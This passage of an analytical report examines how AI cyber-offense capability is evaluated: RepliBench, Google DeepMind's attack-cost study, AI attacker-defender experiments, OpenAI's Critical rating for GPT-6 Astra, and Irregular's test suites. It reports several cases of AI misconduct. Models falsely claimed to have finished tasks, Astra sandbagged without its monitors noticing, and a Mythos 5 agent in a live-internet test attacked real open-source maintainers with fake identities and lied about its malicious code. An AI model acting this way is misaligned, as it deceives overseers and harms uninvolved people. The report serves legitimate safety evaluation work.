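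The control group also needs rethinking. In 2024 AISI defined uplift by comparison with existing tools such as internet search, but by mid-2026 existing tools included agents that could solve every challenge in RAND's set. A new model can't show any uplift over those agents on these challenges, however dangerous it may be, while almost any recent agent would show a huge uplift over a search engine. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it would add to the tools attackers already have, and measuring that requires harder targets than RAND's.

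It is also getting harder to say who counts as a novice. *Skill or Shortcut* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) studied six years of data from Carnegie Mellon's security competitions and concluded that students can now get right answers without building the skill. In 2026 the median time to a first solution of a hard challenge was five minutes. A researcher who sorted volunteers by past competition results might class people who are good at using AI as experts, and then find that taking the AI away makes a large difference to their performance.

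These definitions matter because developers use uplift to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's policy for setting its threshold at "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker without saying how much uplift is material. Under such a rule, two people could disagree about whether the model in RAND's trial had crossed the threshold, one citing the size of the 18-point estimate and the other its lack of statistical significance.

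Uplift in the original sense is still an open question for skilled attackers. Meta's experts gained nothing measurable from Llama 3, but that test used a 2024 chatbot and easy targets. On a network that an agent cannot get through alone, a specialist might recognise a promising lead and redirect the agent towards it, and the two might succeed where either would fail alone. Testing this would require scarce experts and difficult targets, and neither RAND study attempted it.

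AI helps defenders too, and RAND notes that tests of offense alone leave this out. At the dental wholesaler, the contractor who comes in two days a week could use the same kind of agent to find and install the missing update. If the contractor did that first, the novice's agent would need another way in.

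## Keeping access and avoiding detection

RAND's agent finished every challenge in under an hour, which left little time for it to lose access or be detected. The theft at the dental wholesaler took four nights. During that time, the shop's server could have restarted, the contractor could have changed a password, or someone could have noticed activity on an accounts computer at three in the morning.

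Persistence is the ability to keep access through events like these, and evasion is the ability to avoid being noticed. An intruder can have either without the other. A remote-control program that starts whenever the server does may be obvious to anyone who looks for it, and an unnoticed intruder may still lose access in a power cut.

AI researchers also use "persistence" when they discuss self-replication, in which a model copies itself to new machines and keeps running there. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's warning that AI is increasing attackers' "speed, scale and persistence", where "persistence" probably has only its everyday meaning, that attackers keep trying. A claim that a model is good at persistence could therefore refer to several different abilities.

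### What RepliBench measured

AISI's *RepliBench*, from 2025, is a set of 20 tests of self-replication containing 65 tasks (a diagram in the announcement gives 86). AISI started from the final outcome, an AI system spreading copies of itself across the internet, and worked backwards to the abilities this would require. The system would have to get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install itself on new computers, and acquire money or computing power to run the copies. It would also have to persist, by which AISI meant keeping access to the new computers and staying out of human control for long periods.

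AISI tested seven models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 tests, and on the hardest versions of 9. The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but bad at passing identity checks, getting model weights past realistic defenses, and setting up copies that would run reliably.

These scores count a task as solved if any of ten tries succeeds, so a model with only about a 7% chance of success per try has a 50% chance of solving it. This is a reasonable measure for attacks that can be restarted after each failure, but a poor one for persistence, because an intruder who makes a mistake on the victim's server may not get another chance.

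RepliBench doesn't show whether a model could keep access to a victim's system, because its tasks had no victim trying to remove the model. One persistence task, for example, tested whether the model could build a system for controlling a network of machines from a fixed specification. But the wholesaler's contractor could wipe the shop's server, and the intruder would have to survive that or find another way in.

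A model does not need to copy itself to a server to control it. The wholesaler's intruder left a small program on the server and worked from elsewhere, and an AI attacker could do the same. A model could also replicate for months on rented computers without breaking into anyone's network.

AISI drew only limited conclusions from the results, even about self-replication. A model that fails some of the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but one that passes them all may still be unable to combine them. Some low scores may also reflect behavior more than ability, because models sometimes reported finishing a task without having done anything, or identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue.

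### Google DeepMind's search for costly stages

Rodriguez and colleagues argued in March 2025 that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. They concluded that testers should find out which stages are expensive and measure how much a model helps with those.

They began with records of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, by groups from over 20 countries. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had collected these. Some attackers had asked AI about published flaws, and others wanted more convincing scam emails or help in sorting stolen documents. From these records and several databases of past incidents, the researchers chose seven types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI:

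- phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website with traffic
- interception of messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands to the database behind a website
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit

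Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for the costly stages, or bottlenecks. They studied detailed reconstructions of past attacks by Mandiant, a Google-owned company that helps organisations recover from break-ins, and surveyed ten offensive security experts at Google. For each stage of 13 major attacks since 2010, including the Equifax breach, the experts estimated how many days a moderately skilled Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000, and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

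| Stage | Bottleneck in how many of 13 attacks | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

One attack, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, accounts for most of the $525,000 average for actions on objectives. Without it, the average falls to $16,500.

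Installation, the stage in which an intruder secures lasting access, took the least expert time of the seven stages, at about four working days. This can be consistent with the researchers' conclusion that AI evaluations pay too little attention to persistence. Four days' work for an expert may be impossible for a beginner, so AI could matter a great deal at this stage without saving experts much time. Some of the work of staying hidden probably also falls under weaponization, when the attacker builds the malware. The experts also based their estimates on what past attackers had done, and staying in a network while its owner tries to force the intruder out may take much longer.

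The researchers chose 50 private tasks from Pattern Labs that matched the bottlenecks and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue up to 30 commands per task. The model solved 11: both trivial tasks, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It did best on operational security, which covers avoiding discovery, hiding who is responsible and adapting to obstacles. It solved 40% of those tasks, compared with 30% for malware development, 11.11% for gathering information and 6.25% for exploiting flaws.

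Each percentage comes from a small group of tasks. The paper doesn't give the group sizes, but if each task belongs to one group, only one set of whole numbers fits the percentages and the total number of tasks. By that count, the model solved 6 of 15 operational security tasks, 3 of 10 on malware, 1 of 9 on gathering information and 1 of 16 on exploitation. The true success rate could be from about 16% to 68% for operational security, and from almost zero to 30% for exploitation.

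Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at operational security because those tasks depend less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. This is plausible, since typing errors were a common cause of failure. But the groups of tasks may also have differed in difficulty. If a disproportionate number of the ten trivial and easy tasks were in operational security, that could explain most of the gap.

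The researchers judged that the model could not give attackers any breakthrough ability. They also concluded that evaluators had concentrated on exploitation and neglected evasion and persistence, where AI showed significant potential. They were right about this neglect, but their own tests only partly addressed it. Six solved puzzles are weak evidence for their view that the model was moderately effective at helping attackers keep access undetected, and a limit of 30 commands is too low to show whether access lasts.

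Gemini's scores are now out of date. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models have become substantially better at specific, well-defined offensive tasks.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

In May 2026, AISI said its results did not show how models would perform against defended company systems, Help Net Security reported. The following month, Fudan University's AgentCyberRange included some defenses but no comparison runs without them.

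In *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated network in each of 20 runs while another AI agent defended it. The defender was Opus 4.6 in half the runs and alias2-mini, a much smaller model, in the other half. The defender got a 30-minute head start to change passwords and tighten settings, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours. The researchers told the attacker to imitate one of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea, because they mainly wanted to know whether investigators could still tell such groups apart.

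The first network imitated a technology company's and had about 20 machines. Some of its equipment and security tools still had their default passwords. The "military" network had about 15 machines and belonged to two organisations, a healthcare provider and a government agency, each behind its own firewalls.

| Network and defender | Attacker wins, by the study's count | Machines taken per run | Runs in which the defender noticed the attack |
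|---|---|---|---|
| Company, Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 2 to 8 | 4, after 21 minutes to 2 hours |
| Company, alias2-mini | 5 of 5 | 6 to 12 | 3, after 8 minutes to 2 hours |
| Military, Opus 4.6 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 5, after 10 to 90 minutes |
| Military, alias2-mini | 0 of 5 | 0 to 2 | 1, after 16 minutes |

The count of wins slightly overstates the split between the networks. In one of the ten company runs, the attacker took only two machines and never controlled the network's central login system. That run fits neither the study's definition of a compromise nor that of a successful defense. In one of the military runs, the attacker also took two machines, but only after the defender's session had ended.

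Detecting the attacker often made little difference. The fastest detection took eight minutes, but in that run the attacker still went on to take over all 12 machines the researchers counted, including the defender's own. In another run, the attacker controlled the whole company network within 84 minutes and the defender never noticed. Changing the default passwords before the attack began helped most. In eight of the ten company runs, the attacker took control of one of the defender's security tools because it still had its default password.

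Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network decided the outcome, whichever model defended it. Two networks are too few to establish that. The company network had preset passwords as well as a more open layout, so either could explain the result. The military network also took much longer to attack in the group's earlier work, where an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours in total to take it over, compared with 4 hours for the company network. The researchers say that their attackers had run out of new approaches to try well before time was up, but a run of five and a half hours is still a weak test of the military network.

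The study also had no runs without a defender, so it can't show how much difference the defenders made. In the group's earlier experiments, AI defenders reduced attackers' success by between 0% and 55%.

The researchers had a commercial interest in the results. Several work for Alias Robotics, which developed alias2-mini and the software that ran the agents, and another works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks. The paper declares no competing interests. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* promotes alias2-mini to defense ministries as a match for a large cloud model. The paper likewise treats alias2-mini and Opus 4.6 as strategically equivalent defenders, since neither changed who won. But attackers took an average of 9.8 machines on the company network against alias2-mini and 4.6 against Opus 4.6, a difference that would matter to a company choosing a defender.

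The experiment only partly tests persistence. The defenders could respond to attacks, and one removed the attacker from a mail server. But the researchers did not systematically record how often attackers kept their access after a clean-up, and no run lasted overnight.

### Monitoring on AISI's own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test in which the institute's staff used several leading models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. The models attacked a staging copy, a separate version used for trying out changes. The copy held no real data, but its monitoring was identical to the live platform's.

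The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data, and the most capable ones succeeded. One found a five-step route for less than £150 in model use. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely to uncover this route. AISI has since fixed the flaws.

AISI had two monitoring systems running at the time. A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, with software on the machines, flagged some of the more aggressive behavior, such as repeated attempts to impersonate other users.

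This is better evidence than most simulations provide, because AISI had no product to sell and relied on these defenses every day. But the evidence is still thin, since "some" could mean one action in three or one in a hundred. AISI doesn't report how long it took to get the first alert, and it wasn't testing whether anyone would have acted on one. The agents were looking for weaknesses as part of an authorised exercise, so they had little reason to be careful about detection.

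A small company is more likely to have something like the basic system than the advanced one, if it has either.

### Are AI attacks noisy?

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the NCSC described the activity of current AI models as noisy and fairly easy for defenders to detect. In December the agency still thought that attacks like those on Zero Energy would probably be detectable.

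There is good evidence that models are noisy when left to themselves. In the June study, most detections came from crude behavior, mainly network scanning and repeated password guessing. Agents in AgentCyberRange repeatedly triggered decoys. Opus 4.6 was imitating some groups known for stealth, but Balassone and colleagues saw no traditional methods of hiding in any run.

But noisy attacks are not always detected. In one of the military runs, the attacker guessed passwords more than 80,000 times and the defender never noticed. The study's table of detection times shows that the defender noticed the attacker in 13 runs and missed it in four (the text says three). Three more runs have no usable time. The median time to detection was 35 minutes, counting the four misses as longer than any recorded time. A defender who responds quickly after 35 minutes might stop an attacker who needs 84 minutes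 to take over a network, but a defender who reads the alerts the next morning would be far too late.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can and that automated defenses will struggle to keep pace. The June study shows one reason for this. Defending agents locked themselves out of machines, and one left a readable password on a computer it was trying to protect. Such a mistake can do more harm to a company, which may lose a day's business, than to an attacker, who loses one attempt.

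It is also unclear whether models are noisy because they can't avoid detection or because they have had no reason to try. AISI's early ranges did not penalise actions that would set off alerts, and an agent with a limited token budget does better if it tries everything quickly. Balassone and colleagues plan to test instructions that emphasise stealth. Gemini's 6 out of 15 is the only result here from tasks that directly rewarded evasion, and that model was weak by current standards.

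Records of real attacks can't show how often AI intrusions go undetected either, because victims report only the attacks they notice. Even if half of all AI intrusions went unnoticed, the reported ones would look just as noisy.

The NCSC's description therefore still fits how models up to about mid-2026 behaved by default. It is much less certain to fit a newer model whose user tells it to stay hidden. The Astra models worked out how Zero Energy's protected services behaved, and a model that can do that might also be able to work out what the monitoring would catch. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching during that test, so we can't tell from it whether the models could have avoided detection. A company without monitoring gets no protection from an attacker being noisy.

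### What a persistence test would need

A proper test would begin by giving every model the same foothold, so that the result didn't depend on skill at breaking in. It would then have to run for weeks. The usual argument is that differences in persistence take time to show. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of finding one model's foothold each day and a 1% chance of finding another's. After 30 days, 21% of the first model's footholds would survive, compared with 74% of the second's. About a dozen runs with each model would usually be enough to detect this difference. In six-hour runs, the chances of discovery would be 1.3% and 0.25%, and testers would need more than a thousand runs with each model.

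That argument is weaker than it looks, because a thousand six-hour runs take about as much machine time as a dozen 30-day runs, and testers could use either if the risk of discovery were the same at every hour. The better reason for long runs is that the risk changes as computers restart, software makers issue monthly updates, passwords expire, and staff who understand the server return from holiday. Most of these events would occur during a month-long test, but almost none would occur in six hours.

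The network would also need active defenders who don't know whether an intruder is present. In the June study, the defenders always had exactly 30 minutes to prepare, which no real company gets. Some runs should have no intruder, only ordinary activity that can cause false alarms. Otherwise a defender could get an excellent score by treating every odd event as an attack, which would be useless in practice.

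Clean-up attempts matter most because they distinguish persistence from merely going unnoticed. Testers could schedule them in increasing order of severity. At the wholesaler, the contractor might restart the server in the first week, change every password in the second and rebuild the server from scratch in the third. After each attempt, the testers would check whether the intruder still had access and, if not, whether and how soon the intruder regained it. A simple program can survive a restart without AI, so testers should include one for comparison, along with some skilled human intruders, to see what the model contributes.

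The main results would be the time until defenders notice the intruder and the time until they have completely removed it. A company that notices on day two but takes until day 25 to remove the intruder has had one for 25 days. If a 30-day run ends with the intruder undetected, testers should record the time as "more than 30 days", just as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Leaving those runs out would exclude the most successful intruders from the average.

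The testers should take all of this from the network's own records. Booz Allen's *the offensive frontier ai as the attacker* describes an index that scores models from network traffic and machine logs instead of the models' claims. Such records are necessary because models in RepliBench reported finishing tasks they had not started.

In April 2026, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy still had no incident response.

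Human defenders would cost more than the model. At the hourly cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, running the model constantly for 30 days would cost about $7,900, or much less if it spent most of the month waiting. Keeping one person on watch around the clock for a dozen 30-day runs would take 8,640 hours, or nearly five years of one person's working time. Testers could use AI defenders for most of the runs and people for two or three, to check whether the AI defenders notice roughly what people would.

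## OpenAI's Critical threshold and Irregular's test suites

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone could finish a month-long persistence test. OpenAI makes these decisions under its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023. For each type of severe harm, the framework describes an ability that would make the harm much more likely, and OpenAI has to put safeguards in place once a model has it. Staff can test whether a model has one of these abilities, even though nobody can determine in advance how much damage attackers would do with it.

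### High and Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the models it released in July, describes the framework's two cyber levels. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the work of finding and exploiting flaws that would be useful in a real attack.

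A model can reach Critical in two ways as well. It can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. Or it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. One of the two is enough at either level, so a model can reach High or Critical without ever entering a network.

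OpenAI can release a model with either rating, but it must first put safeguards against misuse in place. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, because it could do serious damage even without a malicious user if it took unauthorised actions.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework defined its cyber threshold by uplift, so a model crossed it if it helped attackers enough to add severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of late 2025, had no fixed cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as an ability to keep investigating. OpenAI's levels are easier to test than an uplift threshold because they depend mostly on what the model can do alone and don't require a control group. Unlike a measure of uplift, they also don't change when rival models catch up.

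### Why GPT-5.6 was High but not Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026. In July it gave the same rating to all three GPT-5.6 models, including the two smaller ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, scored 96.7% on a set of 63 CTFs that OpenAI picked because an earlier model rarely solved them. OpenAI also used CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks web applications without seeing their source code or a description of the flaw. The company scored models on how often a single attempt succeeded, partly because defenders can look for attackers who make many attempts.

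To see whether Sol met the Critical threshold, OpenAI ran VulnLMP, a harder test in which the model spent days looking for flaws in widely used, hardened software such as browsers. Sol found credible memory flaws and in some cases gained partial control of the program, but it never built a complete exploit. OpenAI concluded that the model searched widely enough but was bad at judging which leads deserved more work and at turning a crash into control of the program.

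AISI got similar results when it tested Sol. The model completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts but never finished Doing Life, another range of similar difficulty with antivirus software on every machine. It reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of its 10 attempts at Doing Life.

### The evidence on Astra

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its next model, Astra, reaching the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the company had delayed Astra's release and was meanwhile offering vetted defenders a version of Sol with fewer restrictions. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

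The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists some numbers that the card shows only in charts.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 newer V8 flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in various software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
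| SEC-bench Pro | Find 183 known flaws in browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | Work out how 262 programs function without source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through 22 pieces of software like those in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

V8 runs the code in web pages. In ExploitBench, which AISI and CAISI also used on Kimi K3, the model gets the flawed code, a short description of the bug and the patch, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It makes five attempts at each flaw. The grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the flawed code to being able to run any program on the target. A model that shows 12 of the 16 over its five attempts scores 75% for that flaw, so it could score 75% on the whole test without completing an exploit.

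Astra's 100% means that, for each of the 41 flaws, it gained the ability to run any program on the target in at least one attempt. But the flaws are old, and its training data probably described some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI acknowledges that the score may be inflated, but its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the score as one of the model's achievements.

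OpenAI therefore built the newer version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. The fall from 100% to 39% can't all be due to memory. The newer figure appears to count only complete exploits, and the newer flaws may also be harder. The comparison between models is more informative, because Astra's rate on the newer flaws was more than three times Sol's. Astra also found two zero-days in V8 during the test and used them in its exploits.

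All but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were zero-days too. OpenAI does not rely on this software alone to contain its models, but it wanted to know how well this first layer would work.

### Two hardened targets

The most direct evidence on the zero-day condition comes from supervised attacks on real products in OpenAI's laboratory. The experts could step in for safety and check results, but were not allowed to give Astra ideas. Astra had source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (parallel helper agents).

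After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser that would let an attacker run commands on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system, and within 12 hours it could turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

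Two targets are few for a condition that requires success in "many" systems. OpenAI describes its targets as "including" these two, so there may have been others. The card doesn't report how many attacks failed, and the browser attack needed a second request from a human. On a strict reading, OpenAI had not quite shown in September that Astra met the zero-day condition.

The rating was still reasonable, because nearly every office computer runs a browser and an operating system, and waiting for ten more successes would have left a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. AISI's Zero Energy tests have since provided evidence for the whole-attack condition.

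OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its conclusion that both GPT-6.2 models are Critical. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did.

That could make future rule-outs less reliable. When researchers told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on purpose, it was able to do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI has not reported the model doing this unprompted in a cyber test. Deliberate failure could make a Critical model look High, but it couldn't produce a false Critical rating, because a model can't fake a working exploit.

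### What the rating changed

Internally, OpenAI encrypted stored copies of Astra, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and added alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it. It paused work that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI had introduced some of these controls shortly before the rating, after models under test attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

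For public use, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests. On prompts designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Refusals alone would still not be enough for a Critical model. If each such prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 would have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once. That estimate overstates the danger, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also runs separate systems that can block an answer or suspend a user.

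Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released model would review code for security but not create exploits. OpenAI planned to let trusted users do more through Daybreak, its access programme for defenders. In November, Daybreak also began offering the specialised model described in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

These restrictions also affect defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the restrictions would prevent some legitimate security work. A company outside the programme may be unable to use Astra to check whether a flaw in its own software is exploitable, which it often needs to know before deciding what to fix first.

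### Irregular's test suites

OpenAI's staff ran all of the tests in the table above. The company also asked for an outside evaluation from Irregular, which used three of its own test suites.

The Atomic Challenges are 22 separate tasks, each with one objective. They cover attacks on simulated networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evasion.

CyScenarioBench tests longer operations. Irregular starts with a real incident, identifies the decisions the attackers faced, and builds a new network where a model has to make similar ones. Some scenarios include simulated employees the model can try to deceive, or meeting recordings in which somebody mentions a password. Monitoring tools respond to the model's actions. The suite therefore covers some of what AISI's first two ranges left out, though Irregular concedes that a simulation can't fully reproduce how defenders and other people behave.

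FrontierCyber uses current, off-the-shelf software and devices with their normal defenses, although Irregular switched off one browser protection in at least one task. The model gets a goal, such as reading another app's files on a phone. Nobody plants a flaw or knows beforehand whether the goal is achievable.

One FrontierCyber run shows how little time a defender may have. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a task in which the model had to break out of a restricted environment for running programs. In the software's public code, Sol found a fix that the developers had made 55 minutes before the test began, which the installed version did not yet include. Sol worked out which flaw the fix addressed and exploited it about four hours into the test. The developers released the fixed version four days later.

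### Scoring how hard an attack is

A success rate means little without a measure of the tasks' difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a method for scoring the difficulty of a whole scenario, usually between 0 and 10. It covers six abilities: finding flaws, exploiting them, reconnaissance, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning. Before any model attempts the scenario, the test's designers score each step separately for every ability except planning.

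If a step needs two abilities, with difficulties *a* and *b*, its combined score is

ln(e^*a* + e^*b* − 1)

so two abilities that each score 3.0 give a step of about 3.7. The harder ability largely determines the result. Irregular combines steps into a scenario in the same way and then adds up to two points for planning. Ten steps of 3.0 come to about 5.3 before planning, which moves a series of easy steps into the medium band.

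This rightly rates a long attack as harder than any of its parts, and the step scores show which steps are hardest. But the scores depend on the authors' judgement, which colleagues at Irregular review, and they estimate how hard a task would be for people. The same task may be much easier or harder for a model.

### What Irregular found

In September, Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of each suite:

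| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| FrontierCyber, all | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Atomic, network attack | 94% | 100% |
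| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the jump on FrontierCyber, because nobody has published the flaws it uses. Astra's successes included running its own code on the server of a widely used database. Irregular found that anyone who could reach such a server over a network could do the same.

The difficulty bands are less convincing. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on Easy than on either, so below the Elite band the predictions were a poor guide to how hard the challenges were for the models. The lack of any Elite success is also limited evidence, because there were only seven Elite challenges. A model that could solve a third of such problems would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

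The suite has also changed. Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (10%) in July, compared with 15% on the September version. Astra's 38% is about two and a half times Sol's score on the same version, but nearly four times Sol's July score.

Evasion stands out because scores hardly changed. In July, GPT-5.5 averaged 54% on those tasks and Sol 56%. Astra never failed an attempt in the other two Atomic domains, so the two challenges it never solved must both have been evasion tasks. Sol had solved all 22 challenges at least once in July. With so few tasks this could be chance, but the results don't suggest that models were improving as quickly at staying hidden as at breaking in. By contrast, Gemini 2.0 Flash had done better at operational security than at exploitation in Google DeepMind's tests.

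### A bug-finding result with an offense conclusion

Most of the September evidence for Critical concerns finding and exploiting flaws. DARPA's contest also involved finding flaws, and its results were weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI's tests deserve more weight because they end with a working exploit instead of a crash. In the browser test, Astra had to use the flaws it found to take control of a computer, which is a real and often expensive stage of an attack. When Google's experts estimated the costs of 13 past attacks, the most frequent bottleneck was weaponization, the stage that includes building exploits.

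But a zero-day exploit matters much more against some victims than others. The dental wholesaler's intruder used an old flaw and would have gained almost nothing from a new one. A bank that installs every update within hours has few old flaws left to exploit, so a zero-day may be the only technical way in. Once inside, the intruder still has to find the valuable data and avoid the bank's security team, and neither the browser test nor ExploitBench covers either task.

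The zero-day condition is therefore a sensible trigger for safeguards but a misleading description of what a model can do from start to finish. The description probably fits Astra, which did well on CyScenarioBench and later on Zero Energy, but the evidence for that comes as much from those tests as from the zero-days. OpenAI's framework would have allowed the same rating without the test results.

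Zero-days are also useful as evidence because the software's maker can reproduce the attack and confirm that the flaw was real and previously unknown, no matter who ran the test. OpenAI and Irregular report the flaws to the makers and withhold product names while systems may still be unpatched. If they named the products afterwards, outsiders could check how many flaws the models had found and how serious they were.

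### Who checks the developer

OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the tests, ran most of them and decided what the results meant. An outside evaluator should make its conclusions easier to trust, but one that the developer pays has a reason to please it. Irregular describes its role only as having "worked with OpenAI", and neither of its reports on these models mentions a fee. Even without a fee, Irregular has reasons to please developers, because it needs their permission to test models before release and leading AI companies use its scoring system. Both reports use the same words to thank OpenAI for its commitment to testing.

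Commercial pressure doesn't seem to have weakened Astra's rating. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited that finding as a reason to stay at High, but it published the finding in the system card and chose Critical. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an outside reading of the card, concludes that Irregular's results support the increase in ability but also show its limits. The two sets of tests differed enough to explain the disagreement, because Irregular kept the model off the public internet while OpenAI's experts gave it web access and dozens of subagents.

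A Critical rating may partly serve OpenAI's interests, though, since a reputation for unmatched hacking ability may attract customers. The harder case would be a model close to the threshold that OpenAI wanted to rate High as its release date approached. The rating would then depend on failed attacks, and an attack can fail because of a small budget, a poor scaffold or a badly chosen target. An evaluator that wanted to keep OpenAI as a client could therefore produce a failure without falsifying anything.

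GPT-5.6 Sol was the nearest example, and AISI's results helped there. Sol failed Doing Life, which was consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate it below Critical. AISI depends on developers for early access to models, but the UK government funds it. Irregular keeps its CyScenarioBench scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests were hard enough or fairly run. Irregular could partly solve this by letting AISI or CAISI choose a few scenarios and rerun them with a larger budget whenever a developer wants to rule out a threshold.

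## Tests on the live internet: the July 2026 incident

OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access when it attacked a real browser, while Irregular kept the model offline. Until the summer of 2026, many evaluators gave models this access because real attackers do much of their work outside the victim's network. The dental wholesaler's intruder began by finding out who worked there, and could then have rented a server, or posed as a supplier and written to the contractor. A sealed range doesn't allow any of these steps unless its designers build them in.

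AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, explains that the institute gave agents open internet access to match what a capable human attacker could do and to let them download tools. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one such test used their access against people and organisations unconnected to the test.

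### What the agents did

AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. Seven models made 122 runs, and AISI counted a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
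| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the activity came from one agent running on Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model than Mythos Preview. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. The agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the change. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent denied the change was malicious when another user of GitHub, the site hosting the project, said it was. The agent then substituted a new version of the malicious code and claimed to have corrected an accident.

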